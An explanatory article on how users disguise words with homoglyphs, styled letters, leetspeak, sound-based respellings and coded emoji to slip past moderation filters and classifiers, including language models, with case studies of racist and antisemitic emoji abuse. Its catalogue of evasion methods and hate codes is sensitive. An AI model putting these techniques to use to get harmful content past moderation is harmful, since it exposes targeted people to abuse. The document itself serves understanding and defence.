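# Emoji and homoglyph substitution to evade content moderation on online platforms

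## What are emoji and homoglyph substitution, and why can a filter miss them?

Emoji substitution and homoglyph substitution are two ways of changing a written message so that people still understand it but software may not recognise it. In emoji substitution, a writer replaces a word, part of a word or a letter with an emoji. In homoglyph substitution, the writer replaces a character with one that looks the same, or nearly the same, but that computers store under a different number. Both occur on social media, where platforms moderate content by checking posts against their rules and removing or restricting those that break them. Software does much of this checking. Some people use substitutions to publish abuse. Others use them because they fear that a filter will wrongly remove their posts about permitted subjects, such as race or sexuality.

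When users make such changes to get past a filter, they are using algospeak, which is altered or coded wording chosen because the user expects an algorithm to penalise the plain wording. Klug, Steen and Yurechko gave an early scholarly definition in *How Algorithm Awareness Impacts Algospeak Use on TikTok*, describing users "intentionally altering or substituting words". Algospeak also includes invented words, such as "unalive" for "kill", and euphemisms, such as "accountant" for "sex worker". The anthropologist Kendra Calhoun gave both examples in an interview for *How do people use self-censorship to avoid having their content suppressed* (Yates, 2024) and noted that the second is older than TikTok. Neither contains an unusual character, so software that looks only for disguised letters will miss them. An unusual character also does not prove that a writer is avoiding a filter. In *Data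 interference*, Di Cristofaro (2025) studied a year of Instagram posts by 13 fashion brands in which emoji and look-alike letters occur, and brands have an obvious interest in decorative lettering.

The best-known forerunner is leetspeak, which replaces letters with digits or symbols of similar shape, such as 3 for e. Its origin is uncertain. Huertas-García, Huertas-Tato and colleagues (2023), in *Countering Malicious Content Moderation Evasion in Online Social Networks*, report one hypothesis that hackers on the early internet respelled words to keep their material out of keyword searches, and another that leetspeak began on bulletin board systems, which preceded web forums, to get around censorship. Gamers later adopted it. The same paper cites research in which leetspeak made spam email harder for machine-learning filters to detect. Look-alike letters also have a history in fraud. In February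 2002, Gabrilovich and Gontmakher showed in *The Homograph Attack* that they had registered a copy of Microsoft's web address containing Russian letters.

### Code points and shapes

A computer stores text as numbers. Unicode, the standard in general use, gives every character its own number, called a code point and written as "U+" followed by hexadecimal digits. The Latin small letter a, for example, is U+0061. Version 16.0 covers more than 150,000 characters in 168 scripts (Jurafsky and Martin, 2025, in the textbook *Speech and Language Processing*). The font determines a character's visible shape, called a glyph, so one code point can appear in many shapes and two code points can share the same shape.

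Unicode's designers deliberately accepted this overlap. Under the principles set out in the Unicode Consortium's *General Structure*, letters in different scripts get separate characters even when they match in meaning, pronunciation or appearance. The capital letters Latin B, Greek Β and Cyrillic В look alike, but their small forms are b, β and в, so a program that treated the capitals as one character could not convert them to lowercase correctly. Removing homoglyphs from the standard would therefore damage ordinary Greek and Russian text.

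The Unicode Consortium's *Unicode Security Mechanisms* (2025) points out that machines easily distinguish character sequences that people may confuse. It focuses on identifiers such as web addresses, where the danger is that a person mistakes a forged address for the real one. In moderation, people usually read the word the writer intended, but the software misses it because it compares code points and the altered sequence is not on its list.

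Emoji also have code points. The grinning face is U+1F600, but many emoji that look like one picture are sequences of several code points. Di Cristofaro shows that the emoji of a woman juggling, with medium skin tone, has five: a juggler, a skin tone, an invisible joining character, a female sign and an instruction to display the result as an emoji. Software does not always keep such sequences together. Di Cristofaro loaded 5,034 emoji into three programs that linguists use to count words, and none divided all of them correctly. In a short test sentence containing emoji and look-alike letters, a human reader would count eight units, but one program counted nine and the other two counted thirteen. These were research tools rather than moderation filters, but any filter that works on words also has to divide text into units.

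Software can correctly identify an emoji's code point but cannot tell from that alone what the writer means. Calhoun told Yates that TikTok users discussing race replace the word "white" with emoji of white objects, such as a tooth. In a post about a dentist visit, the same emoji means a tooth.

### One word written three ways

Suppose a platform's blocklist, the list of words that a filter searches for, contains "coffee". The simplest kind of filter uses exact matching, which looks in each post for the same six code points in the same order.

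| What the user writes | Code points | What a reader understands | Does it match "coffee"? |
|---|---|---|---|
| coffee | U+0063 U+006F U+0066 U+0066 U+0065 U+0065 | coffee | Yes |
| cоffee, with a Cyrillic о | U+0063 U+043E U+0066 U+0066 U+0065 U+0065 | coffee | No |
| ☕ | U+2615 | coffee, if the context suggests it | No |

The Cyrillic letter looks like the Latin one it replaces but has a different code point. This changes only one of the word's six code points, but that is enough for an exact-match filter to treat it as a different word. The emoji conveys the same meaning as the listed word but shares no code points with it.

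The two changes therefore need different remedies. Software can convert look-alike letters to one standard form before it checks the blocklist, which is a type of normalisation. The existing entry for "coffee" will then match again, without the software having to work out what the post is about. Converting letters can't turn ☕ into "coffee", and Unicode's name for the character, "hot beverage", fits tea just as well. The platform could add the emoji to the blocklist, but the filter would then flag every post that contains it, and most of those flags would be false positives, meaning acceptable posts that the system wrongly treats as violations. To do better, software or a person has to judge the emoji together with the rest of the post.

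### How a classifier splits text

Platforms use classifiers for judgements of this kind. A classifier is a trained model that assigns content to a category, such as hateful or not hateful. Before it processes a text, a separate program cuts the text into pieces called tokens, which are not necessarily whole words, and replaces each token with a number from a fixed vocabulary.

Jurafsky and Martin explain byte-pair encoding, a widely used way of building that vocabulary. The procedure starts with single characters, finds the adjacent pair that occurs most often in a large body of text, and joins it into a new piece. It then repeats the search with the new piece included. In the textbook's example, "set new new renew reset renew", n and e are the most frequent pair, so they become "ne", which the next round joins with w to make "new". Real systems do this tens of thousands of times and end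 with vocabularies of roughly 50,000 to 200,000 pieces. Most of the common English words are then single pieces, while rare words are split into several.

Replacing one Latin letter with a Cyrillic look-alike can turn a common word into a rare sequence of tokens. The rules that join Latin letters into "coffee" do not apply across the Cyrillic о, so the program may split the word into a c, the Cyrillic letter and one or more tokens for the remainder, depending on its vocabulary. During training, the classifier learned from many sentences containing the usual token for "coffee", but few or none containing this sequence. *Ontological Instability and Statistical Amplification* (2026) gives the same explanation for errors in a detector of machine-written text, where look-alike letters turn common tokens into rare or unknown ones that the detector's learned statistics do not cover.

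Fragmentation also causes problems in undisguised text. Jurafsky and Martin compare a Spanish recipe sentence with its English translation. The tokenizer kept all 14 English words whole but split 16 Spanish words into 33 tokens, because such vocabularies are built mostly from English text. They warn that very small pieces can represent meaning poorly. A rare character therefore makes a miss more likely, but not certain. The loss is usually partial, since the other words in the post remain intact and may reveal the subject. A classifier can also learn disguised spellings if its training examples include enough of them.

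Splitting may not be a problem for an emoji such as ☕, which is common enough that it could well have its own token. But the classifier will still go wrong if its training examples contain the emoji only in its everyday use. The Oversight Board, which reviews moderation decisions at Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, addressed this problem in *Multiple Case Decision* (2026), a ruling on racist emoji. Meta's *Emojis Targeting Black People Bundle* records the Board's recommendation that the company audit its training data and keep adding hateful uses of emoji in all languages. Meta replied that the data already include such examples and that it generally updates them every day. The reply does not show how often the classifier gets a new use right.

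Newer systems may narrow the gap. Meta says in *Transforming content enforcement with AI* (2026) that the more advanced models it is phasing in can interpret emoji and fast-changing code words. The early results it published with this claim cover scams, sexual solicitation and impersonation, so they don't measure performance on emoji.

### Where a miss can occur in moderation

Moderation systems differ between platforms and may run several checks at once, but a simplified sequence is a blocklist, a classifier, user reports, human review and then a decision about the post. TikTok's *California AB 587 Social Media Companies Terms of Service Report* (2026) describes most of these steps. Automated checks come before publication. In 2024, more than 96% of the content that TikTok's automated technology removed for breaking its policies came down before anyone viewed it. Software therefore makes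 the first decision about many posts, and sometimes the only one, which helps explain why people with quite different aims write with the software in mind.

Both substitutions can get past a keyword blocklist. TikTok uses keyword lists to find variations of prohibited text as well as the plain form, so such a list may catch a familiar disguise that exact matching would miss. Its staff add new keywords as they discover them, so a spelling or emoji use they have not yet seen can pass.

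At the next stage, the classifier, a substitution can succeed without hiding the message completely. Meta's *How enforcement technology works* (2022) describes one model that predicts whether a post is, for example, hate speech, and a separate system that decides whether to delete it, demote it or send it to a person. TikTok removes a post automatically when its system is highly confident of a violation and passes doubtful cases to its staff. If a homoglyph or an emoji lowers the system's confidence, the post may go to a reviewer instead of being removed automatically, or its score may be too low to trigger any action.

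Once a post is public, readers can report it. A homoglyph gives little protection against this, because readers see the ordinary word. An emoji gives more, since some readers will not know the coded meaning and others will take it for a joke. In either case, an audience that shares the writer's views may never report the post. A report also does not guarantee human review. Meta says that when its technology can analyse reported content, the decision whether to act is automated, so a reported post can go back to the kind of software that missed it the first time. TikTok's systems may also send videos with many views to moderators for a further check, whether or not anyone has reported them.

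A Cyrillic о in place of a Latin o rarely affects a human reviewer's judgement, because the two look alike on the screen. Emoji are harder for reviewers. Meta's *How technology helps prioritize review* says that its software is good at detecting repeated violations and that people handle the difficult decisions, but people miss coded meanings too. In one Oversight Board case, 62 people had reported an Instagram comment containing monkey emoji, and both the automated systems and the human reviewers left it up. Meta also trains its software on reviewers' decisions, so a reviewer who reads a hateful emoji as harmless may give the next version of the classifier a misleading example.

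Instead of removing a video, TikTok can exclude it from the For You feed, its main stream of recommendations, or make it harder to find in search. It also blocks or redirects searches and hashtags that violate its rules. Those blocks apply to particular terms, so blocking the ordinary spelling may leave a disguised spelling searchable. Users can appeal both removal and exclusion from the feed, and TikTok sends the appeals to human moderators.

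## Which substitutions do people use?

A substitution works only if readers can recover the original word. They can do this from the substitute's appearance, sound, or meaning, or from a convention they share with the writer. Each method in this list generally leaves software less of the original word to work with than the one before it.

### Appearance

Homoglyphs take readers the least effort, since most never notice the Cyrillic о in "cоffee". Styled letters are easier to spot. Unicode includes alphabets meant for mathematics, and a user can use one to write "𝕔𝕠𝕗𝕗𝕖𝕖". The result looks like a decorative font, but the characters are different. The double-struck capital 𝔸 is U+1D538, while an ordinary A is U+0041. Di Cristofaro's definition of homoglyphs includes these letters because it covers very similar shapes as well as identical ones.

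Adding an accent is a milder change. *Among the New Words* (Hughes, Calhoun and colleagues, 2024), a survey of algospeak for the journal *American Speech*, lists "gäe" among several respellings of "gay". An English reader ignores the two dots.

Leetspeak ranges from simple to elaborate. *An Evaluation of Chat Safety Moderations in Roblox* (2026), a study of the gaming platform's chat filter, contrasts basic forms that people can read easily, such as "h4cker" and "n00b", with forms that use many more symbols. Huertas-García and colleagues built a program that generates disguised words, with five settings for visual complexity. The simplest leetspeak replaces only vowels, as in "v4ccin4tion". More elaborate versions also replace consonants, sometimes using several punctuation marks to draw a single letter.

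Writers can also keep every letter and insert characters between them. The same team gives the example "C.O.V.I.D.-1.9", which an exact-match filter misses because full stops interrupt the listed sequence. An invisible character has the same effect without showing on the screen. Platforms can't safely delete every invisible character because some have legitimate uses. Without Unicode's zero-width joiner, for example, the emoji of a woman juggling can split into separate pictures. The program also reverses the order of syllables, so readers have to rearrange them.

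Chinese writers can disguise a character by replacing it with something that looks similar. For example, 吃 ("eat") consists of 口 on the left and 乞 on the right, which are also separate characters. Written together, 口乞 looks like a slightly wide 吃, but software receives two characters that together mean nothing. This example comes from *"Newspaper Eat" Means "Not Tasty"* (Wan, Li and Huang, 2026), a study of coded language in Chinese reviews on Google Maps. *SinoGlyphBench* (2026) tests language models on similar shape-based disguises. It compares models' decisions about original Chinese texts with their decisions about disguised versions, in 176,916 paired evaluations. The disguises made moderation worse across the 12 models.

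### Sound

Readers recognize "seggs" as "sex" by saying it aloud or imagining the sound. The respelling follows an existing English pattern. Hughes and colleagues explain that "seggsy" voices the consonant sound between the vowels in "sexy", changing "ks" to "gz", as in "exact". They add that no form of this kind is the most common, because writers can use the language's entire sound system. That makes sound-based respellings hard to list in advance.

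A homophone sounds the same as the word it replaces, or nearly so. Some are ordinary words or strings of ordinary words, such as "sir-come-sized" for "circumcised", which Calhoun mentioned to Yates. Wan and colleagues separate these from homophones that make no sense as written. In the reviews they studied, 炒鸡 ("fried chicken") stands for 超级 ("super"), and a restaurant review could easily mention fried chicken. 灰常 stands for 非常 ("very") but reads literally as "grey often", so software that looks for odd word combinations can more easily detect it than 炒鸡.

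Chinese speakers also use Latin letters to represent sounds. The reviews include 好c for 好吃 (*hao chi*, "tasty"), where c stands for *chi*. Other spellings use Chinese characters to imitate English words, such as 古德 (*gu de*, literally "old virtue") for "good". Readers need to know both writing systems, and sometimes both languages, to understand these spellings.

Emoji can also stand for words that sound like the name of the picture, just as a picture of an eye can stand for "I" in a children's puzzle.

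### Meaning and shared convention

The simplest substitution is an emoji that depicts the word it replaces, such as ☕ for "coffee". Other emoji show an object that has the property the word describes. TikTok users replace "white" with emoji of white objects, including a glass of milk and a sheet of paper, and Hughes and colleagues also record 🖤 in place of "Black". The surrounding words usually show which property is meant. In "🥛 people", for example, the word "people" suggests that the milk stands for "white".

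Replacement words can rely on meaning in the same way. "Blank google docs" refers to white people through the colour of an empty page.

Readers have to learn what a conventional substitution means from the group that uses it. The watermelon emoji, 🍉, is a well-known example. According to Hughes and colleagues, the fruit has been a Palestinian protest symbol since the 1967 war, after which Israel banned displays of the Palestinian flag until the Oslo accords of 1993. When the emoji reached keyboards in 2015, users quickly added it to posts about Palestinian subjects. The fruit shares the flag's colours, but a reader who doesn't know the history is likely to take the emoji for just a piece of fruit.

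As more people learn a coded term, readers rely less on working out its meaning and more on convention. "Unalive" began as a workaround and is now general slang, so many readers no longer have to decode it.

The table uses "coffee" wherever possible, so that only the kind of change differs.

| Kind | Harmless example | What readers need to know | What reaches the filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Homoglyph | cоffee, with a Cyrillic о | Only the ordinary word | One unexpected code point |
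| Styled letters | 𝕔𝕠𝕗𝕗𝕖𝕖 | The ordinary alphabet | Six mathematical letters |
| Accents | cöffee | That the dots don't matter | One accented letter |
| Leetspeak | c0ff33 | Which letters the digits resemble | A mixture of letters and digits |
| Added spaces or punctuation | c.o.f.f.e.e | To ignore the full stops | Six separate letters |
| Invisible character | coffee, with a zero-width character inside | Only the ordinary word | The usual letters and an extra code point |
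| Respelling by sound | kawfee | How the word sounds | An unlisted spelling |
| Homophone | flour, for "flower" | How the word sounds, and the context | A common word with another meaning |
| Latin letter for a Chinese character | 好c, for 好吃 ("tasty") | Chinese and its Latin spelling | One Chinese character and one Latin letter |
| Emoji that depicts the word | ☕ | What the picture shows | A common emoji |
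| Emoji with a group meaning | 🍉, for Palestine | The group's convention | A common emoji |

### Substitutions in several steps

In "🌽 star", the corn emoji stands for "porn" only because "corn" rhymes with it. The writer replaces "porn" with "corn" and then replaces "corn" with a picture of it. Readers reverse these steps, and the word "star" helps them because it often follows "porn" but rarely follows "corn".

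Regular readers have probably learned the corn emoji's second meaning, "porn", as a convention, so they don't need to work it out from the picture and the rhyme. Hughes and colleagues link the spread of "corn" to an April Fool's joke in 2016, when the largest pornography website posted about a dozen videos of actual corn.

The phrase "le dollar bean" developed from "lesbian" partly by accident. In "le$bean", the dollar sign looks like the s it replaces, and "bean" sounds like the end of the original word. TikTok's text-to-speech feature then read the symbol aloud as "dollar". A lesbian couple posted a video with the mispronunciation, and Calhoun told Yates that the phrase became a popular way for lesbian users to describe themselves. Calhoun gives the original spelling as "le$bean", but one passage in Hughes and colleagues gives it as "le$bian", in which case the synthetic voice may have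 supplied the "bean" as well. A filter for look-alike symbols could find the dollar sign in either spelling, but "le dollar bean" contains no symbol to convert.

Wan and colleagues found chains of similar length in restaurant reviews. Emoji for "spicy chicken" (*la ji*) stand for the Chinese word for "trash", which sounds the same apart from the tone of one syllable. A hamburger emoji forms part of an expression meaning "silly", because the first syllable of *hanbao*, "hamburger", sounds like *han*, the word for "silly" in that expression. The origin of "Newspaper eat", the phrase in the paper's title, is even less obvious. *Bu hao chi*, "not tasty", can sound like *bao chi* when spoken quickly. The characters for *bao chi* mean "newspaper" and "eat", and a reviewer wrote the literal English translation, so an English speaker can't work out the complaint from the words alone.

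### Four jobs of an emoji

The examples so far use an emoji in place of something else, but emoji also change the meaning of text that is otherwise complete.

- **Replacing a word:** "I need a ☕ before work."
- **Replacing a letter:** "I need a c⭕ffee before work."
- **Turning a neutral sentence hostile:** "Our new manager starts today 🤡."
- **Softening the look of a hostile sentence:** "Nobody asked for your opinion 😊."

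Deleting the emoji usually shows its function. Without it, the first sentence is missing a word, the second has a misspelt word, the third becomes an ordinary announcement, and the fourth is still rude. Only the first two are substitution in the strict sense, because the emoji replaces a word or a letter. The test can fail on informal posts. "Going out ☕" reads as complete without the emoji, but readers need the emoji to know where the writer is going.

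The jobs also create different problems for software. If an emoji replaces a letter, the software may be able to restore the spelling. Huertas-García and colleagues trained a network to find disguised words, and reported in a later summary that it also recognised emoticons in place of letters, although their own program did not generate that disguise. The clown after the sentence about the manager leaves no spelling to restore. The words are undisguised and harmless, and the insult comes only from combining them with the emoji, so a filter that removes emoji before checking the text would miss it.

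A smiling emoji after a hostile sentence may lead a classifier or a human reviewer to take the remark for a joke, although a blocklist would still match any listed words in it. The Google Maps reviewers do something related, but they write their complaint in code and use the surrounding text to make the review look positive or neutral.

The same emoji can serve different purposes in different posts, and a post can contain several emoji. The number of "emoji used to evade moderation" therefore depends on whether researchers count only emoji that replace text or also those that change a sentence's tone.

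### How researchers classify the tactics

Most published classifications group substitutions by how the writer changed the text, rather than by what the reader needs to know to understand it, and they differ according to the material studied.

The most detailed account of individual words comes from linguists. Calhoun and Fawcett, in *They Edited Out her Nip Nops* (2023), studied TikTok creators, and Hughes and colleagues list the seven categories that resulted:

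- symbols and other non-letters, which include numbers, accents, added spaces and emoji;
- new sound patterns, such as "seggsy";
- new uses of word parts, such as the "un-" in "unalive";
- replacement words, such as "accountant";
- deliberate swaps of initial sounds, as "belly jeans" would be for "jelly beans";
- reinterpreted spellings, which appear to cover "LeG BooTy" for "LGBT";
- words that fit a pattern of sounds or rhythm, as "hydrophobic" does for "homophobic".

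This scheme puts a dollar sign used for an s and a tooth emoji used for "white" in the same category, since neither is a letter. That is reasonable for a study of linguistic creativity, but the two differ for moderation because normalisation can handle the dollar sign and not the tooth.

Huertas-García and colleagues had the narrower aim of generating and detecting what they call word camouflage, so their classes are ones that a program can produce by rule: leetspeak, inserted punctuation and reversed syllables. A further label covers mixtures, which, according to the summary, their detector had difficulty distinguishing from plain leetspeak or plain punctuation. The classes describe altered spellings well, but they don't cover "accountant" or "🍉", because neither involves a changed spelling.

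Wan and colleagues put much more emphasis on sound. Their seven classes are homophones that form real expressions, homophones that don't, phonetic letters, emoji, look-alike characters, sound-based codes between languages, and sentences that can't be decoded at all. The emphasis on sound suits Chinese, where many characters share a pronunciation. They count an expression as coded only if its users intend to disguise their meaning, so they excluded a Beijing dialect expression that outsiders found just as puzzling as a code. Two annotators agreed almost perfectly on which reviews contained coded language, and their recurring disagreements were mostly about whether an expression was dialect or code.

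TikTok users can also make substitutions in speech and video. The essay *@lgosp3@k*, by erynn young, covers silent mouthing, spelling a word aloud, gestures, borrowed foreign words and omitted words. It divides emoji into three groups that correspond closely to meaning, sound and convention: those that show what they mean, those that work through the sound of the object's name, and those whose changing meanings users have to keep up with. It also includes disclaimers, such as a label stating that sensitive content is fake. These may be attempts to influence moderation, but they aren't substitutions because they leave the content itself unchanged.

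*Algospeak as Register-Potential* (2026), published at the same university, also covers writing, sound and video, and proposes a preliminary taxonomy based on observed TikTok posts. It treats the strategies as an emerging register, a variety of language suited to a particular situation, like legal or scientific language. This approach explains how a caption, a synthetic voice and an image can carry parts of the same message, as in the history of "le dollar bean", whereas a scheme limited to characters would record only the caption.

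*You can't say that on TikTok*, Dawson's 2024 thesis at the University of British Columbia, also identifies several linguistic categories but connects them with a different threat, malicious reporting by other users. Dawson argues that users maliciously report posts about stigmatised subjects, and that these reports lead the moderation algorithm to enforce those users' biases as if they were platform rules. Creators respond by trying to control who sees their posts as well as what the software detects. The thesis's subtitle spells "censorship" as "cxnsxrshxp", which English readers can decode but which no longer matches the dictionary word.

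The same item can thus be classified in different ways. Wan and colleagues give each coded expression only one label, based on its most visible feature, so they count the hamburger as an emoji even though readers need sound to decode it. Calhoun and Fawcett classify 🌽 as a non-letter substitution and the written word "corn" as one based on sound. Researchers who use different schemes could report different shares of emoji, homophones and replacement words for the same posts.

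### Hiding from software and being understood

*Algospeak, Hiding in the Open* (Fillies, Robertson and Hancock, 2026) describes the usual choice of substitutions as a trade-off, because each further change makes a message harder for software to detect but also harder for people to understand. A post made of random symbols, for example, would avoid every filter, but nobody would understand it. The paper uses the term "Majority Understandable Modulation" for the point at which most of an audience can no longer follow most of the message, where modulation means the amount of alteration.

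Researchers tested word alterations on 20 short sentences of COVID-19 misinformation. A language model identified the six words in each sentence that had most influenced its classification of the sentence as misinformation. A researcher then altered progressively more of these words, starting with the most influential, to produce five versions of each sentence with roughly 10% to 50% of the words changed. Repeating this for seven kinds of alteration, including respellings, abbreviations, pictures and code words, produced 700 messages.

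Seven language models then judged whether each message contained misinformation. In a separate task, they tried to reconstruct the altered words, as a measure of understanding. The researchers fitted S-shaped curves to the results to estimate how steeply performance fell and the amount of alteration at which it crossed 50%. As alterations accumulated, detection fell significantly in 45 of the 49 combinations of model and alteration type. For GPT-4o-mini, the model analysed in most detail, reconstruction also fell significantly for six of the seven types.

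The experiment supports the general direction of the trade-off more than any particular threshold. The comprehension test used models instead of people, and each model saw one isolated sentence without the context a follower has from earlier posts, comments or the video itself. The procedure also altered the most informative words first, so some loss of both detection and understanding was almost inevitable. The same models served as both "reader" and "filter", with different instructions. A platform could ask a model to decode a post before judging it, so the model may still catch a message that it can reconstruct.

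Fillies and colleagues expect readers to tolerate more disguise when they share more knowledge with the writer. A community that has used a code for months can tolerate more than strangers can. A convention can therefore hide a word completely and still communicate with its intended audience. Nearly everyone who can read the language can understand a word containing a homoglyph, but the rest of the word, and often the rest of the sentence, remains open to inspection.

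Knowledge of a code also spreads beyond the group that uses it. After the US Supreme Court removed the federal right to abortion in 2022, "camping" became a code for helping people travel to other states for abortions. Hughes and colleagues quote the scholar Kari Nixon, who objected that "a code isn't a code if you tell everybody what the code is". Once a term is well known, moderators can easily add it to a blocklist. The essay by young raises the same risk for algospeak in general and argues that methods of alteration last longer than particular words, because users can apply a known method to a new word.

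Some writers want to keep certain people from understanding them. Fillies and colleagues assume that writers of algospeak want to exclude machines and reach as many people as they can, which suits someone spreading misinformation. Hughes and colleagues describe algospeak as including some people and excluding others, which fits the Google Maps reviewers better. A negative review can bring social pressure or retaliation, so a customer may want the complaint to be clear to other Chinese speakers but not to a restaurant owner who relies on machine translation.

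Disguised words can cause problems even for readers who understand them. *Sexual violence and algospeak, or my case against grape* (2025), a researcher's blog post, objects to "grape" as a replacement for "rape" partly because it makes posts harder to find for people seeking solidarity. It also makes posts harder to hide for people who want to avoid the subject. A survivor who filters out "rape" may still see a post that uses "grape", because the personal filter misses the substitute for the same reason a platform's filter might.

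## How do emoji carry hateful and extremist messages?

After England's football team lost the Euro 2020 final on penalties in July 2021, people posted many racist comments on the Instagram pages of three Black players, Bukayo Saka, Marcus Rashford and Jadon Sancho. Some contained rows of monkey or ape emoji. BBC News says in *Instagram admits moderation mistake over racist comments* that it reported one of these, a comment on Saka's page with several orangutan emoji. Within minutes, Instagram replied that its technology had found that the comment "probably doesn't go against our guidelines".

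The comment was plain to anyone who knows the old racist comparison of Black people to apes, and a reader had already reported it. Adam Mosseri, the head of Instagram, told the BBC that the company uses software to prioritise reports, and that the software had wrongly marked some of these comments as benign instead of referring them to human moderators. He said Instagram had fixed the fault. BBC News then reported several more racist comments and emoji to Instagram, and heard nothing about the outcome.

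Descriptions of Instagram's wider response differ sharply. Instagram's policy director, Tara Hopkins, told a parliamentary hearing that the platform had removed 15,000 comments between 11 and 13 July, over 70% of them within an hour and 90% within a day (Home Affairs Committee, *Oral evidence*, 2021). *Euro ’21 Final, racism and Instagram* describes a test of the reporting tools by a campaign group, the Center for Countering Digital Hate. Its researchers reported racist comments from 105 accounts and found 24 hours later that Instagram had removed six of the accounts.

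Both sets of figures can be right. Instagram's percentages cover only comments it removed, so they leave out those it missed. The campaign group counted accounts, which its own researchers had picked, and Instagram can delete a comment without closing the account that posted it. But the group also listed comments that Instagram had not acted on, including 42 that compared players to monkeys and 17 that contained the N-word. The first figure does not separate emoji from words, and the second shows that Instagram also missed undisguised slurs.

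At the hearing on 8 September, the committee's chair, Yvette Cooper, had screenshots of gorilla and monkey emoji and the N-word from posts on the players' pages. The posts were five to seven weeks old and had taken two minutes of scrolling to find. Facebook (2021), Instagram's parent company, replied in a letter that it had removed all five items within minutes of investigating them. The letter explained that an emoji may break no rule on its own, and that a moderator often needs to see who sent it, to whom, and whether the writer was condemning abuse or committing it. Hopkins had also told the committee that Instagram had since added certain strings of emoji to its comment filter, because people mostly used those strings for abuse. Blocking a string causes fewer false positives than blocking a single monkey emoji.

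The letter also says that Instagram found 95.1% of the hate speech it acted on that spring before anyone reported it. Like the removal times, this figure covers only content that Instagram caught, so it does not measure how much of all the hate speech on the platform Instagram found. The Home Affairs Committee (2021) was not persuaded and wrote in December that Instagram's hate speech policies had major gaps for racist emoji, although Hopkins had said that such emoji broke the policies "100%". The BBC's evidence suggests that the fault lay in enforcement rather than the policies, though a player who gets the reply "probably doesn't go against our guidelines" cannot tell which was at fault. *Tackling online hate speech one emoji at a time* (Kirk, 2021) linked the episode to weaknesses in automated detection that the Hatemoji project had just measured.

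### What the players' union counted

The Professional Footballers' Association (PFA), the players' union in England, had warned about emoji the year before. For the PFA's *AI Research Study on Online Abuse* (2020), the data company Signify used machine learning to examine 825,515 public tweets sent to 44 well-known current and former players. The study covered the six weeks of "Project Restart", when English football resumed during the pandemic. Signify identified over 3,000 explicitly abusive messages. The percentages that the union published have different bases:

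| Figure | What it is a share of | What it describes |
|---|---|---|
| 43% | Premier League players in the study | Those who received targeted, explicitly racist abuse |
| 56% | All the discriminatory abuse identified | Abuse that was racist |
| 29% | Racially abusive posts | Posts that used emoji |
| 50% | All the abuse recorded | Abuse received by just three players |

Press reports were imprecise about the second row. Warshaw's *Report finds 43% of players in EPL racially abused on social media* gives 56% as the racist share of all 3,000 abusive messages, but the union's wording applies the figure only to discriminatory abuse, which may be a smaller group. On Warshaw's reading, about 1,680 tweets were racist and about 490 of those used emoji, which would be roughly 16% of the abusive messages and six in every 10,000 tweets examined. If some of the abuse was not discriminatory, the number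 of racist emoji tweets was lower.

Two later figures are easy to confuse with these. Sky Sports' *Two in five Premier League players received abuse on Twitter* also reports a figure of 56%, from the union's follow-up study of the 2020–21 season, but this is the share of racially abusive posts that had been removed. Simone Pound, the union's head of equalities, told the MPs that over a third of abuse is "in an emoji context", without saying whether she meant all abuse or only racist abuse.

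The 29% is still the best early figure for emoji in racist abuse, but it covers only one platform, one summer and a few famous targets. Half of the abuse went to three players who had spoken out against racism, so a few bursts of hostility could have shifted the result. The union says Twitter's algorithms were not effectively intercepting racist emoji. If Twitter removed racist words more reliably than emoji before Signify collected the tweets, emoji would make up a larger share of the collected abuse than of the abuse people sent.

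### How an ordinary emoji acquires a hateful sense

For *The Hidden Language of Harm*, Zhou, Xiao and colleagues (2025) collected tweets from 2019, picked out the likely offensive ones with one model and checked them with GPT-4. This left 9,285 tweets, some of them attacks on people and others ordinary swearing. GPT-4 then assigned every emoji a role: offensive in itself, intensifying the offence, softening it, or unrelated to it. It classed only a few emoji, such as the middle finger, as offensive in themselves. The most common emoji in the other three roles overlapped considerably, so the same emoji could intensify the offence in one tweet and soften it in another.

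The researchers also drew 1,000 tweets for each of the most common emoji. The emoji with more than 30% offensive tweets were usually pictures of things, which people used to dehumanise someone or to suggest a body part. Faces with a positive or neutral expression had lower rates. A language model supplied all these labels, and an emoji in an offensive tweet did not necessarily make it more offensive. The pattern still fits the football case, where the insult depends on a picture of an animal.

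Emoji can acquire hateful meanings in much the same ways as other substitutions acquire theirs. Often the emoji illustrates an existing insult, so readers who know the stereotype understand it without explanation. Cohen Montemayor (2025), in *CyberWell Policy Recommendations*, a submission by a non-profit that campaigns against online antisemitism, traces the antisemitic use of the rat emoji to Nazi propaganda that depicted Jews as vermin, and that of the nose emoji to a 12th-century caricature.

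The history behind a hateful emoji can differ between languages. According to the submission, antisemitic posts often contain the monkey emoji in Arabic, where it alludes to some interpretations of a verse in the Quran, but rarely in English. A moderator who knows the emoji from English football could recognise the insult in an Arabic post but misidentify its target.

Antisemitic users also write "juice" for "Jews" because the words sound alike, and then replace "juice" with the juice-box emoji, 🧃. The emoji itself doesn't suggest this meaning to someone who hasn't heard the pun. The corn emoji came to mean "porn" through the same two steps.

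An emoji can also gain a hateful meaning from an event, when a group keeps using it afterwards. *Coded Hate*, a guide by the ADL, an American organisation that campaigns against antisemitism, gives the example of the fire extinguisher, 🧯. In late 2023 the far-right Polish politician Grzegorz Braun used an extinguisher to put out Hanukkah candles in the parliament building in Warsaw. Extremists began celebrating almost immediately and added the emoji to antisemitic posts as a symbol of "fighting back" against Jews. No stereotype or pun had connected the object with Jews before then.

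These emoji keep their old meanings as they gain new ones. Most people who post 🧃 presumably mean juice. Many users post the watermelon emoji to support Palestinians, but some use it as a racist reference to Black people, which has a different history.

### Context and deniability

An emoji and the words around it may be insulting only in combination, so a small change to either can remove the insult. The Oxford Internet Institute's *AI's coming home* illustrates this with a hateful sentence in which an emoji completes the words "Black footballers are". Replacing the emoji with a heart makes the sentence friendly, and keeping the emoji but changing the words to "My favourite animals are" makes it harmless.

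A hateful comment may consist only of emoji. Cohen Montemayor describes a Jewish influencer who posted a family photograph for Rosh Hashanah, the Jewish New Year, and received rat and devil emoji from two users. Their meaning depends on the photograph, the holiday and the influencer's profile, which identifies her as Jewish. Software that receives only the text of the comment lacks this context. CyberWell therefore recommends that Meta assess such comments together with the post they answer. The orangutan emoji on Saka's page raise the same difficulty, since they are abusive because of whose page it is.

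Dependence on context also helps people who want to deny what they meant. *From Dogwhistles to Bullhorns* (2023), a study of coded political language, defines a dogwhistle as an expression that sends one message to the general public and another, often taboo, to an in-group. The literal meaning gives the speaker plausible deniability, because anyone who objects has to argue that the speaker intended the in-group message.

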